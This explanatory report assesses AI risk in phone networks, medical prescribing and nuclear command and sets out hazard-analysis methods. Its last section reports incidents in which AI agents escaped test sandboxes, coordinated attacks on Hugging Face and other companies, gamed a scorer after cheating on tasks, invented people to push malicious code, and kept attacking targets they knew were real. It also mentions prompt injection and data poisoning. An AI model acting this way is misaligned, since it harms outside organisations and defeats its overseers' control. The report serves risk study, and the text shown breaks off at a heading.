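# AI-caused harm through communications, medical diagnosis and nuclear command: judging the risk and choosing safeguards

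## The three systems and how AI reaches them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise need human judgement. Engineers either train it on data or write an expert's rules into it. Companies, clinics and armed forces now use it in three systems where a mistake can kill many people: the networks that carry calls, messages and public warnings; the diagnosis and treatment of illness; and the command of nuclear weapons. AI could falsify or block messages, misdiagnose many patients in the same way, or help cause a nuclear launch. How serious each danger is depends a good deal on where the AI sits in the system and what it is allowed to do there. Both are easiest to see by following a piece of information through each system until somebody acts on it.

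### Communications

A communications system consists of a network and the messages people send over it. The network is the cables, the radio masts and the software that assigns phones to masts and routes calls. When the network breaks, calls drop or never connect, and somebody usually notices, whereas a forged message arrives normally over a working network. An AI system can break the network only if it has or can get access to the controls, but it can send a false message with just an account or a phone line, which any customer has.

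When a person makes an emergency call, the network estimates where the phone is and routes the call to the centre that covers that area. A call-taker asks questions and decides what to send, and an ambulance crew drives to the address on its screen. No ambulance comes if the call is lost, and it goes to the wrong street if the location is wrong. Public alerts travel in the opposite direction. An official writes a warning and chooses an area, the alerting system checks that the official has the authority to send it, and the mobile networks broadcast it to phones in that area. The people who receive it then shelter, leave or ignore it. Alerts are needed because few of these people can see the flood or fire themselves when the warning arrives.

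### Medicine

In medicine, a symptom or a scan leads to a diagnosis, and the diagnosis leads to a treatment. Several people are normally involved. Someone takes the history or the image, a clinician interprets it, and a pharmacist, nurse or surgeon carries out the clinician's orders.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an acne treatment app in the US state of Utah that puts nearly the whole chain into one piece of software. Patients scan their face and fill in their medical history. Nolla Health's software then rates how oily the skin is, scores the acne from clear to severe, weighs that score against the history, picks one of eight creams or other topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. If the score is wrong, everything after it is wrong too, and the pharmacist has little chance of noticing. Nolla's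 chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that each prescription carries a clinician's name, even though no person writes it.

Acne creams are low-risk, which is presumably why Utah allowed them. But the same chain of steps leads from a chest scan to cancer treatment, and the weak point is again the first step.

### Nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and order or forbid the use of nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how the American system would work in a large first strike. Its designers had to balance the conflicting demands that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

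The chain starts with infrared satellites, which would probably detect the heat of a missile launch first, and ground radars, which would then look for the missiles. The US requires warning from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one kind isn't mistaken for an attack. The warning starts a series of conferences in which officers assess the data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, the president, the secretary of defense and the senior commanders join. An intercontinental attack may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes, depending on where the missiles come from, and missiles launched from submarines or from nearby may leave only a few.

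Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers present options, some from existing plans and some adapted to the crisis, and the president picks one and proves his or her identity with codes from a card. The Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, turn the decision into a short encrypted order and send it by several radio and satellite routes at once. Crews compare the order with sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm and act independently, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Finally, most of the weapons have electronic locks that only an authenticated command can open. According to Hays, the designers meant these locks to slow things down.

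Other nuclear states have different command arrangements. British submarine captains, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case they lose all contact. There is no public evidence that American captains have anything similar.

Nearly all of the later checks guard against an order the president did not give and do not test whether the warning was true. If a false alarm persuades a president that missiles are on the way, the order is genuine, its codes match, and it passes every lock. So an AI system with no connection to the weapons could still matter a great deal if it helps produce the warning.

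### Acting on information that nobody can check in time

The ambulance crew, the pharmacist and the missile crew can each check the form of what reaches them but not the substance, at least not alone or in the time available. They can confirm that the call came from a real phone, that the prescription has a valid name on it, or that the codes agree. The time available varies enormously. A doctor who doubts a repeat prescription can usually wait a day for a blood test, while a president under attack can't wait an hour.

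All three systems benefit from a second source that does not share the faults of the first, such as another kind of sensor, a laboratory result, or a call back to a number the recipient already knows. AI can weaken this safeguard without anyone intending it. If one program processes both the satellite data and the radar data, an error in that program may appear in both and look like confirmation. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once because they share a fault.

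### What kind of AI, and what it may do

Much of the recent concern is about two kinds of AI system, large language models (LLMs) and AI agents. An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, and it can often take images or sound as input. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) points out that modern LLMs contain billions or even trillions of adjustable values. With so many values, nobody can tell why an LLM gave a particular answer just by looking at them. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. Many agents are built around an LLM.

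Much of the AI in nuclear systems consists of narrow programs for single tasks. Mishra and Reiner describe such programs and say that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify. Some of the programs follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. This makes them easier to test, but the rules can still be wrong.

An AI system's level of access, meaning what it is allowed to do in a given system, matters more for judging risk than the software's label. The four levels are reading data only, advising a person, changing data that others rely on, and acting without prior approval. The table gives an example of each.

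| Level | Communications | Medicine | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Collect fault reports from masts | Find past results in a patient's record | Combine sensor data into one display |
| Advise | Propose a repair to an engineer | Suggest a diagnosis to a doctor | Rate a heat signal as a probable launch |
| Change | Edit the records that tie phones to places | Write a summary into the patient's record | Relabel an object in the warning database |
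| Act | Reroute traffic | Send a prescription to a pharmacy | Transmit an order to the forces |

The bottom right-hand cell is hypothetical. Most nuclear-armed states have policies that require human judgement and authorisation, according to Mishra and Reiner.

The level depends on both the AI system and its task, so the same LLM may advise in one hospital and act in another. "Change" is perhaps the easiest level to underrate, because a doctor who receives advice from software knows that it is advice, but may not realize that software wrote a line in a patient's record.

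Two common terms describe arrangements around the second level. Decision support is software that gathers information or proposes options while a person decides. A human in the loop means that nothing happens until a person approves it. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, promised the Senate in March 2025 that there would always be a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise back to the warning stage. But a person who approves a warning has only minutes to do so and can judge only what the screen shows.

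People in these fields describe similar steps. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of the French operator Orange describes AI progressing from assisting people to recommending actions, then to acting within set limits, and eventually to running operations across several parts of the network. Annett and Giordano's *Losing the Loop* (2026) places American military AI on a scale of increasing autonomy that starts with analysis tools.

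### Where AI was at work in 2025 and 2026

In communications, some AI systems already operate at the "act" level, but for narrow tasks. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that the American operator Verizon has used its own program to remove manual steps from the process of handing wireless broadband customers over from one radio technology to another. Verizon's vice-president for network planning also said that the company had demonstrated AI adjusting radio coverage and steering traffic in a live network. Verizon plans to install the underlying control platform, made by the Swedish supplier Ericsson, nationwide in 2026, along with programs that detect faults and explain their causes.

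Verizon may be ahead of the average operator. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Ai, gli agenti nelle reti, ecco le telco pioniere* reports on a study of AI agents at 50 operators worldwide by the research firm TeckNexus Intelligence. At 54% of the operators, people still carry out what the agents recommend. At 42%, the agents complete routine tasks alone and people step in for exceptions. TeckNexus could verify only one operator that had gone further. The analysts say this contradicts much of the marketing about "autonomous networks". Pearce (2026) writes in *Autonomous networks are one thing* that operators are nevertheless pushing towards such networks, even as the most advanced AI models expose new security risks.

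Medical AI can also be described as more autonomous than it is. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the software an autonomous AI agent and says it covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. Yet according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months in a clinician still had to authorise every request, so the system was at the "advise" level.

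Utah's AI prescribing pilot shows why the difference between the "advise" and "act" levels matters. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor as too complicated. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. That 9% is about 6.5% of all requests (72% × 9%), or one in fifteen. The doctors' requests for more information don't prove that the AI was wrong, but at the "act" level these prescriptions would go out without the second look that patients get at the "advise" level.

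Utah's acne pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, has a timetable for moving from one level to the other. For the first 100 patients, a physician checks every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its prescriptions afterwards, once a week. After that, a physician need only review 10% of prescriptions, once a month. An assessment made in the pilot's first weeks would therefore describe a different arrangement from the one most later patients will meet. The software can also change. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary on the Doctronic pilot is cited by TechTarget, warns that once a health service has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to alter it substantially with much less scrutiny than it first received.

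The public evidence is thinner for nuclear command. The clearest example is missile warning. Mishra and Reiner (September 2025) describe systems that use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its path and pass the result to human operators for validation, which fits "advise". The technique dates back to at least the 1970s, when American satellites were already recognising the heat of missiles automatically. Mishra and Reiner also mention Pathfinder, a program that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for the command that watches over North American airspace. It looks closest to "read", although their source is a 2021 press report and the program may have changed since. More ambitious uses do not seem to be a priority for now. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks (2026) that putting AI into nuclear operations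 was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continued.

### Three causes of harm

The same bad outcome can come about in three ways. In an honest error, the AI system does the task it was built for and gets it wrong. In an attack, people make the system go wrong on purpose. They may plant false material in the data it learns from (data poisoning), or place text or an image in its input that it wrongly treats as an instruction (prompt injection). In a misaligned action, the system serves a goal its operators did not intend. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of open fault reports in a phone network might close the reports without repairing anything. The agent has not made a mistake, and no outsider has interfered. Agents have gone beyond their instructions in documented incidents, and TelecomTV notes that people in the telecoms industry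 are now asking how far they can trust such agents.

The three causes can be hard to tell apart. Prompt injection can turn an agent against its operators, but it counts as an attack because a person planned it. An investigator who finds a wrong entry in a patient's record may not know at first which cause produced it.

Honest error, deliberate attack and misaligned action are still worth keeping apart, because evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. Doctronic is an example. The cases in which its software and the clinicians disagreed are evidence about honest error, and in the company's analyses the risk to patients in those cases ranged from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm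 to typical users. That may well be right, but an attacker, unlike a typical user, will look for the rare input on which the software fails, however well it performs on average. Misaligned action is even harder to rule out by testing, because an agent can act correctly in every situation its testers thought of and still do something nobody wanted in one they didn't. For this risk, the agent's level of access matters more than its test score, since an agent that can only read fault reports cannot close them.

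## Estimating how much harm a given level of access allows

An assessor can put a rough ceiling on the harm an AI system could do before knowing how often it fails, or why. The ceiling depends mostly on what the system can reach and on who acts on its output. The assessment has six steps:

1. List everything the AI system can read and everything it can change.
2. Find out who, or what, acts on its output, and how soon.
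3. List the outputs that would be dangerous.
4. For each dangerous output, find the check that would catch it.
5. Ask whether that check shares a fault with the AI.
6. Estimate how many people a missed error would reach, and whether anyone could undo the harm.

Suppose a chain of clinics wants an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The agent would read patients' records, add notes to them and send orders to pharmacies.

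The list of what the system can read and change has to cover what its tools can do together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, and the email reveals the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked properly. At the clinics, an assessor might find that other software reads the notes the system writes, so a wrong note could affect treatment at a hospital the system isn't connected to.

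The official description of who decides can be misleading. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, studied software being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The doctor officially makes the decision, but if the hospital obliges doctors to use the alerts, the software constrains that decision and is in effect in control. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have evidence against it, can have the same effect without any rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that this bias can turn the person who makes the final decision into someone who only watches the AI make it. An assessor should therefore ask how often people overrule the system. If they never do,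 it is safer to assess the system as if it carried out its own advice.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives four possibilities to check when looking for dangerous outputs: an action is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. The prescribing agent could leave a diabetic without insulin, renew a blood thinner for somebody who has started to bleed, renew a drug a week after the tablets ran out, or keep renewing one that the patient should take for only six weeks. The missing action is probably the easiest to overlook, because an AI that does nothing leaves no output to review.

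The check on each dangerous output has to work, and a written procedure is poor evidence that it does. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Maintenance work had disabled the sound alarm that would have alerted the air traffic controller, without his knowledge. As Leveson and Thomas recount, the design also depended on two controllers being on duty, which had not been true at night for some time, and on the airline training its pilots to obey the on-board collision warning over the controller, which it did not do. Someone assessing the system from its documents would have counted all three safeguards as present.

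At the clinics, the obvious check is the pharmacist. A pharmacist would probably stop a dose ten times too high, but would have no reason to stop a normal dose for a patient whose kidneys have failed if the pharmacy never receives the blood test. A check that works against one dangerous output can be useless against another, so the fourth step considers each dangerous output separately.

The last step covers scale and reversibility. A patient given the wrong acne cream can stop using it, but nobody can reverse a fatal bleed. Scale depends on how many people the system serves and how long an error goes unnoticed. One model shared by many hospitals can repeat the same mistake in all of them.

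### Checks that fail together

The fifth step deserves the most effort, because common-cause failures make a system look safer than it is. Engineers often add a second safeguard and assume it will work when the first fails. Leveson and Thomas give two cases in which it didn't. The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had more than one way to shut off the well, but they shared a cause of failure. The space shuttle Challenger relied on pairs of rubber seals called O-rings. Years before the fatal flight, tests had disproved the assumption that the seals would fail independently, but nobody had recorded this in the database at the centre where managers made the launch decision.

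With AI, the shared fault is often in the information that the checks use. If the pharmacist's software reads a patient's allergies from the same record that the agent edits, a wrong entry misleads both. A second LLM that reviews the first one's work may have learned the same mistake from similar text. A human reviewer who sees only the AI's summary is not independent either. Tracing each check's information back to its source shows whether the AI could have altered it along the way or whether both checks rely on the same source. A laboratory result that goes straight from the laboratory to the pharmacist passes this test.

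### The engineering method behind the steps

The first five steps resemble system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed for finding hazards in complex systems. Older methods mostly break a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the estimates. STPA also looks for accidents in which no part fails. In one example from the STPA handbook, a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012 so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software was designed to prevent reverse thrust in the air, so it kept the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, from deploying. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed and applied high engine power to stop faster, but this sped the aircraft up and it hit a highway embankment.

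STPA has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that would cause a loss if conditions outside the system were at their worst. At a nuclear power station, for example, engineers can't control the wind or how close the nearest city is, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. Second, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Third, the analyst checks every command in the diagram for the four kinds of dangerous action. Fourth, the analyst works out how each dangerous action could happen.

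This often happens because whoever gives the command is wrong about the situation. The Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface because it mistook signal noise from the landing legs for touchdown. The prescribing agent would have a similar problem if its list of a patient's other medicines were out of date.

The fourth step depends heavily on the analyst's imagination, and beginners get stuck there. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They invented the method, so their claim calls for some caution, but the examples show a kind of accident that adding up the failure rates of parts would miss. For the same reason, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted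 Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast X-rays.

Doshi and colleagues have adapted STPA to AI agents. They start with everyone the agent affects, ask what each person values, and turn each value into a loss. For the calendar agent, privacy becomes the loss of private information. They then write requirements, for example that emails about a changed meeting must leave out private reasons, and turn these into rules that software can enforce. A rule can forbid a sequence of actions, require one, allow one without approval, or make the agent get a person's approval first. Separate software intercepts every tool call and applies the rules, so the agent can't get round them by ignoring its instructions. The clinics could, for example, forbid orders for any drug the patient does not already take, require a recent blood test for certain drugs, and send doubtful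 cases to a doctor. They would need to keep those cases few, because people who get too many approval requests stop reading them properly.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of such agents, using a program that tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when there were no rules, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still do its job. This is stronger evidence than a high score on sample tasks, but the test used a small model, not a running agent. The guarantee covers only the harms that somebody thought to write down, and it depends on correct labels. If a forged laboratory result is labelled "verified", the rules will let it through. Doshi and colleagues say that in safety-critical settings agents may warrant very limited autonomy, or may not belong there at all.

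An assessment can also go out of date. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining an AI system, updating it or using it more widely can make its safeguards inadequate. STPA, as usually applied to systems with fixed abilities, does not typically consider this cause of harm. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem at a chemical company, which decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. The catalyst's composition and manufacture later changed, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. Its engineers still treated the catalyst as inert when they designed the next plant, which also had a serious accident. The clinics would need to repeat the six steps whenever the vendor changes the model or the agent gets a new tool.

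Analysts now use LLMs to help with STPA, which brings back the problem of shared faults. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the method to such a tool and identifies several hazards, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. If the clinics used the same LLM to prescribe and to look for dangers in prescribing, it might well miss the same problems in both tasks.

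### Putting numbers on honest errors

For systems that make many similar decisions, a simple formula gives an estimate:

severe harms = decisions × error rate × share not caught × share severe

Suppose the agent makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong, which is 5,000 errors. Pharmacists and patients miss 10% of those, leaving 500, and 10% of the missed errors do severe harm, so 50 patients a year are severely harmed. If a shared fault makes the checks miss half the errors, that rises to 250. The table varies one or two of the numbers at a time, but every row assumes 1,000,000 decisions and severe harm from 10% of missed errors. All the numbers are invented.

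| Case | Decisions wrong | Errors missed | Severe harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5% | 10% | 50 |
| AI makes half as many errors | 0.25% | 10% | 25 |
| Check shares a fault with the AI | 0.5% | 50% | 250 |
| Half as many errors, but a shared fault | 0.25% | 50% | 125 |
| Two checks with unrelated faults | 0.5% | 1% | 5 |
| Two checks that miss the same errors | 0.5% | 10% | 50 |

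Even if the AI's errors are halved, the shared fault leaves the figure at 125, two and a half times the starting figure. A second check gives either a tenfold reduction or none, depending on whether it misses the same errors as the first. The same logic applies to two warning sensors in a nuclear system.

The "share not caught" has to be measured on errors the AI actually makes. A pharmacist may catch 90% of the slips that human doctors make, such as a misplaced decimal point, but far fewer of an AI's errors if those look plausible. The "share severe" refers only to errors that got past the check, which may be more or less dangerous than the rest. Measuring either share takes a deliberate test. The clinics could place known errors among the orders, under close supervision and with nothing dispensed, and count how many the pharmacists stop. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists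 recommends testing AI for nuclear command with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and the same advice applies to testing with pharmacists.

### Where averages mislead

The formula needs rates, but there are none for the worst outcomes. No state is known to have launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in about eighty years. That is reassuring, but it is consistent with a wide range of annual risks. If the chance had been 3.7% every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no such launch in eighty years (0.963^80). A chance of one in a million per year would also fit the record. Even a longer record would be a weak guide to a system with new AI in it, because the past systems used different technology.

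Engineers can try to calculate the rate of a rare event when they can't observe it directly. Leveson and Thomas object that such calculations treat failures as random events with stable probabilities, which doesn't fit how software and people behave. They cite an airliner's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas advise against using any estimate of likelihood as a reason to ignore a hazard. By that reasoning, the formula can be used to compare safeguards, but a small result doesn't justify ignoring a dangerous output.

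An attacker can also invalidate the calculation by finding the rare input on which the agent fails and using it repeatedly, which raises the error rate from 0.5% to nearly 100%. Doshi and colleagues similarly note that AI filters that screen an agent's actions raise the chance of detecting an attack, but a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. A misaligned agent that keeps doing the same unwanted thing could exceed the average error rate by just as much. STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, examines how an opponent could cause a hazard. *SAMD* (2026) uses it to look for ways of feeding false data to medical devices that contain AI.

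Estimating harm is probably still useful for catastrophes, because an assessor can often compare safeguards without knowing how likely the event is. Suppose an attacker has taken control of the prescribing agent. The number of harmful orders it can send is at most its sending rate multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. With invented figures of 2,000 orders an hour for ten hours, the limit is 20,000 orders. An alarm that cuts the time to two hours lowers the limit to 4,000, a cap of 100 orders an hour lowers it to 1,000, and the two together lower it to 200. This ranking does not depend on the chance of an attack, as long as that chance is the same in each case. The cap has to be set where the agent cannot change it, or the attacker will remove it.

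Bounds of this kind work less well for nuclear weapons, because a single false warning or order may be enough to cause a launch. The assessor has to use scenarios instead, starting from an unauthorised or mistaken launch, tracing each path by which the AI's output could lead to it, and identifying the paths that have no independent check. The Federation of American Scientists' memo similarly ranks uses of AI by their place in the nuclear enterprise. Without using a probability of war, it rates software that models the ageing of warheads as a lower operational risk than software for early warning or decision support.

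Scenarios can show that one safeguard blocks more paths to harm than another, but not whether a government should spend its next million on nuclear warning or on hospital records. That decision requires judging how likely each harm is, and experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Harms that combine

The method so far assesses one system at a time. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that this could understate the danger. In his model, AI will cause several distinct harms, these will together be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total could amount to a catastrophe. By catastrophe he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is far worse than disruption to a hospital or a phone network.

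The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Bales supports it by arguing that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. For instance, disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is happening, and a series of emergencies uses up the people and money needed for the next one. He cites Covid, which at its peaks left the British health system with little spare capacity. He also notes that an AI that makes mistakes less often than the people it replaces could still do more harm if its rare failures bring down a whole interconnected system.

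Bales does not claim that any of this is likely. He compares his approach to NASA's planning for a space mission, in which engineers look into any plausible failure. He also deliberately sets aside cases where AI helps with defence or where one harm reduces another, as when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation. His paper therefore gives a reason to look for interactions but no estimate of their size.

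Communications, medicine and nuclear command interact most directly through the phone network, which carries many of the checks that medicine and nuclear command rely on. In a hypothetical case, a military base receives a forged order to raise its alert level. The duty officer is supposed to confirm such orders by calling headquarters on a known number, which would normally expose the forgery within a minute, but the network is down. The outage alone would have been a nuisance, but combined with the forged order it may put the base on alert, which a rival state's satellites may then notice. The outage could even make the order more convincing, since an officer might expect communications to be cut at the start of a real attack.

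The number of forged orders that get through depends on whether forgeries and network outages are connected. Suppose the call catches 99% of forged orders when the network is up, and the network is down 1% of the time. If outages and forgeries happen independently, about 2% of forgeries get through, roughly 1% because the call fails to expose them and 1% because there is no call. If the attacker causes the outage or waits for one, all of them get past this check, which is fifty times as many, even though the network and the officer are as reliable on average as before.

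The same problem arose with aircraft batteries in 2013. The aircraft had a system to clear smoke if a battery malfunctioned, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system. So the fifth step should cover what each check needs to work, such as electricity, a phone line or a person with time, and whether the event it guards against could take that away. For example, the duty officer and a pharmacist who phones the doctor about a strange prescription both need the network.

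One remedy is a second route for the call that shares no equipment with the first. Another is a rule for what to do when confirmation is impossible. For a routine prescription, the rule can be to wait, but an ambulance dispatcher who waits may let somebody die. Nuclear forces face the hardest choice, because waiting could block a genuine order and acting could carry out a forged one.

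## What is known about AI agents acting outside their instructions

Honest errors are common enough to be counted. Misaligned actions are rarer and harder to spot, and much of the evidence about them comes from incidents that AI developers, testers and victims disclosed between July and November 2026. In most of these incidents, an agent entered a computer system without permission. Most happened during tests, but a few occurred in everyday use.

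### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest case began during a July 2026 test at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used flaws in an internal software service to reach the internet and leave each other messages, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

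The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. A few copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also took over part of an application on Modal, another cloud platform, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

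*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. These agents soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

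The agents' written reasoning shows that this was not just confusion about where they were. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Another held back until a different agent posted "GO" on the board. Some refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. An agent is therefore a poor check on another agent if the other's messages can persuade it to join in.

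Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how far the intrusion went or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the evidence on those questions comes mostly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

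### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude's instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that hosted the tests.

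In four of the runs, the model Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a newer model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by the time it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything.

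Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for much of what happened, since the agents were doing their assigned task in what they took to be a simulation. Anthropic's view is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which wrote in all four runs that the target was real but never stopped because of this. The research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign but admits that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

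The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July, for which AISI had deliberately left internet access open. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

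Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, about one in five of the 43 runs with that model. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

The overall rate was about one run in 23,500 in Anthropic's investigation and one in 12 in AISI's. But Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across a large collection of tests, while AISI also counted failed attempts, in a single exercise with open internet access. Neither rate can be used to estimate the error rate of an agent in a hospital or a phone company.

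A similar case followed in October at WorkOS, an American company that makes tools for software developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), a researcher was testing a hacking agent when it left its isolated environment and entered the company's internal sales tool. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) says that the agent took customers' names, contact details and parts of their correspondence. WorkOS and an outside forensic firm confirmed that the researcher's tool was responsible. The researcher says that the breach was unintentional and that they have since deleted the data.

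### Cases in which nobody asked for hacking

In June, an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. The intrusion did little damage, but it is perhaps the most relevant case for ordinary users of agents, because the task was desk research. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, taken credentials or deleted anything.

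OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of old runs, but didn't report it until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later. The government then ordered a review and published 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government did not release the review's findings, so most of what the public knows about the agent's actions still comes from OpenAI.

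In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark the problems supposedly came from, looked for administrators' credentials and posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server and connected to it again, which shows that closing one route may not be enough. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm. The experiment is weak evidence of how often this behaviour would occur elsewhere, because an order never to give up strongly encourages it.

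Reports from live use are less detailed. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes Muse, a Meta agent that read an employee's private messages without being asked. Meta called this an isolated incident and blamed several other unwanted actions on false output by the model, which would make those honest errors. The article also cites the security company NewCore, which counted 31 attempts in five days by two xAI agents to get into apps on NewCore employees' accounts, all unsuccessful. One owner had told the agent four times not to act on its own. NewCore sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in such findings, but its employees were using the agents normally.

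### How likely this makes misaligned action

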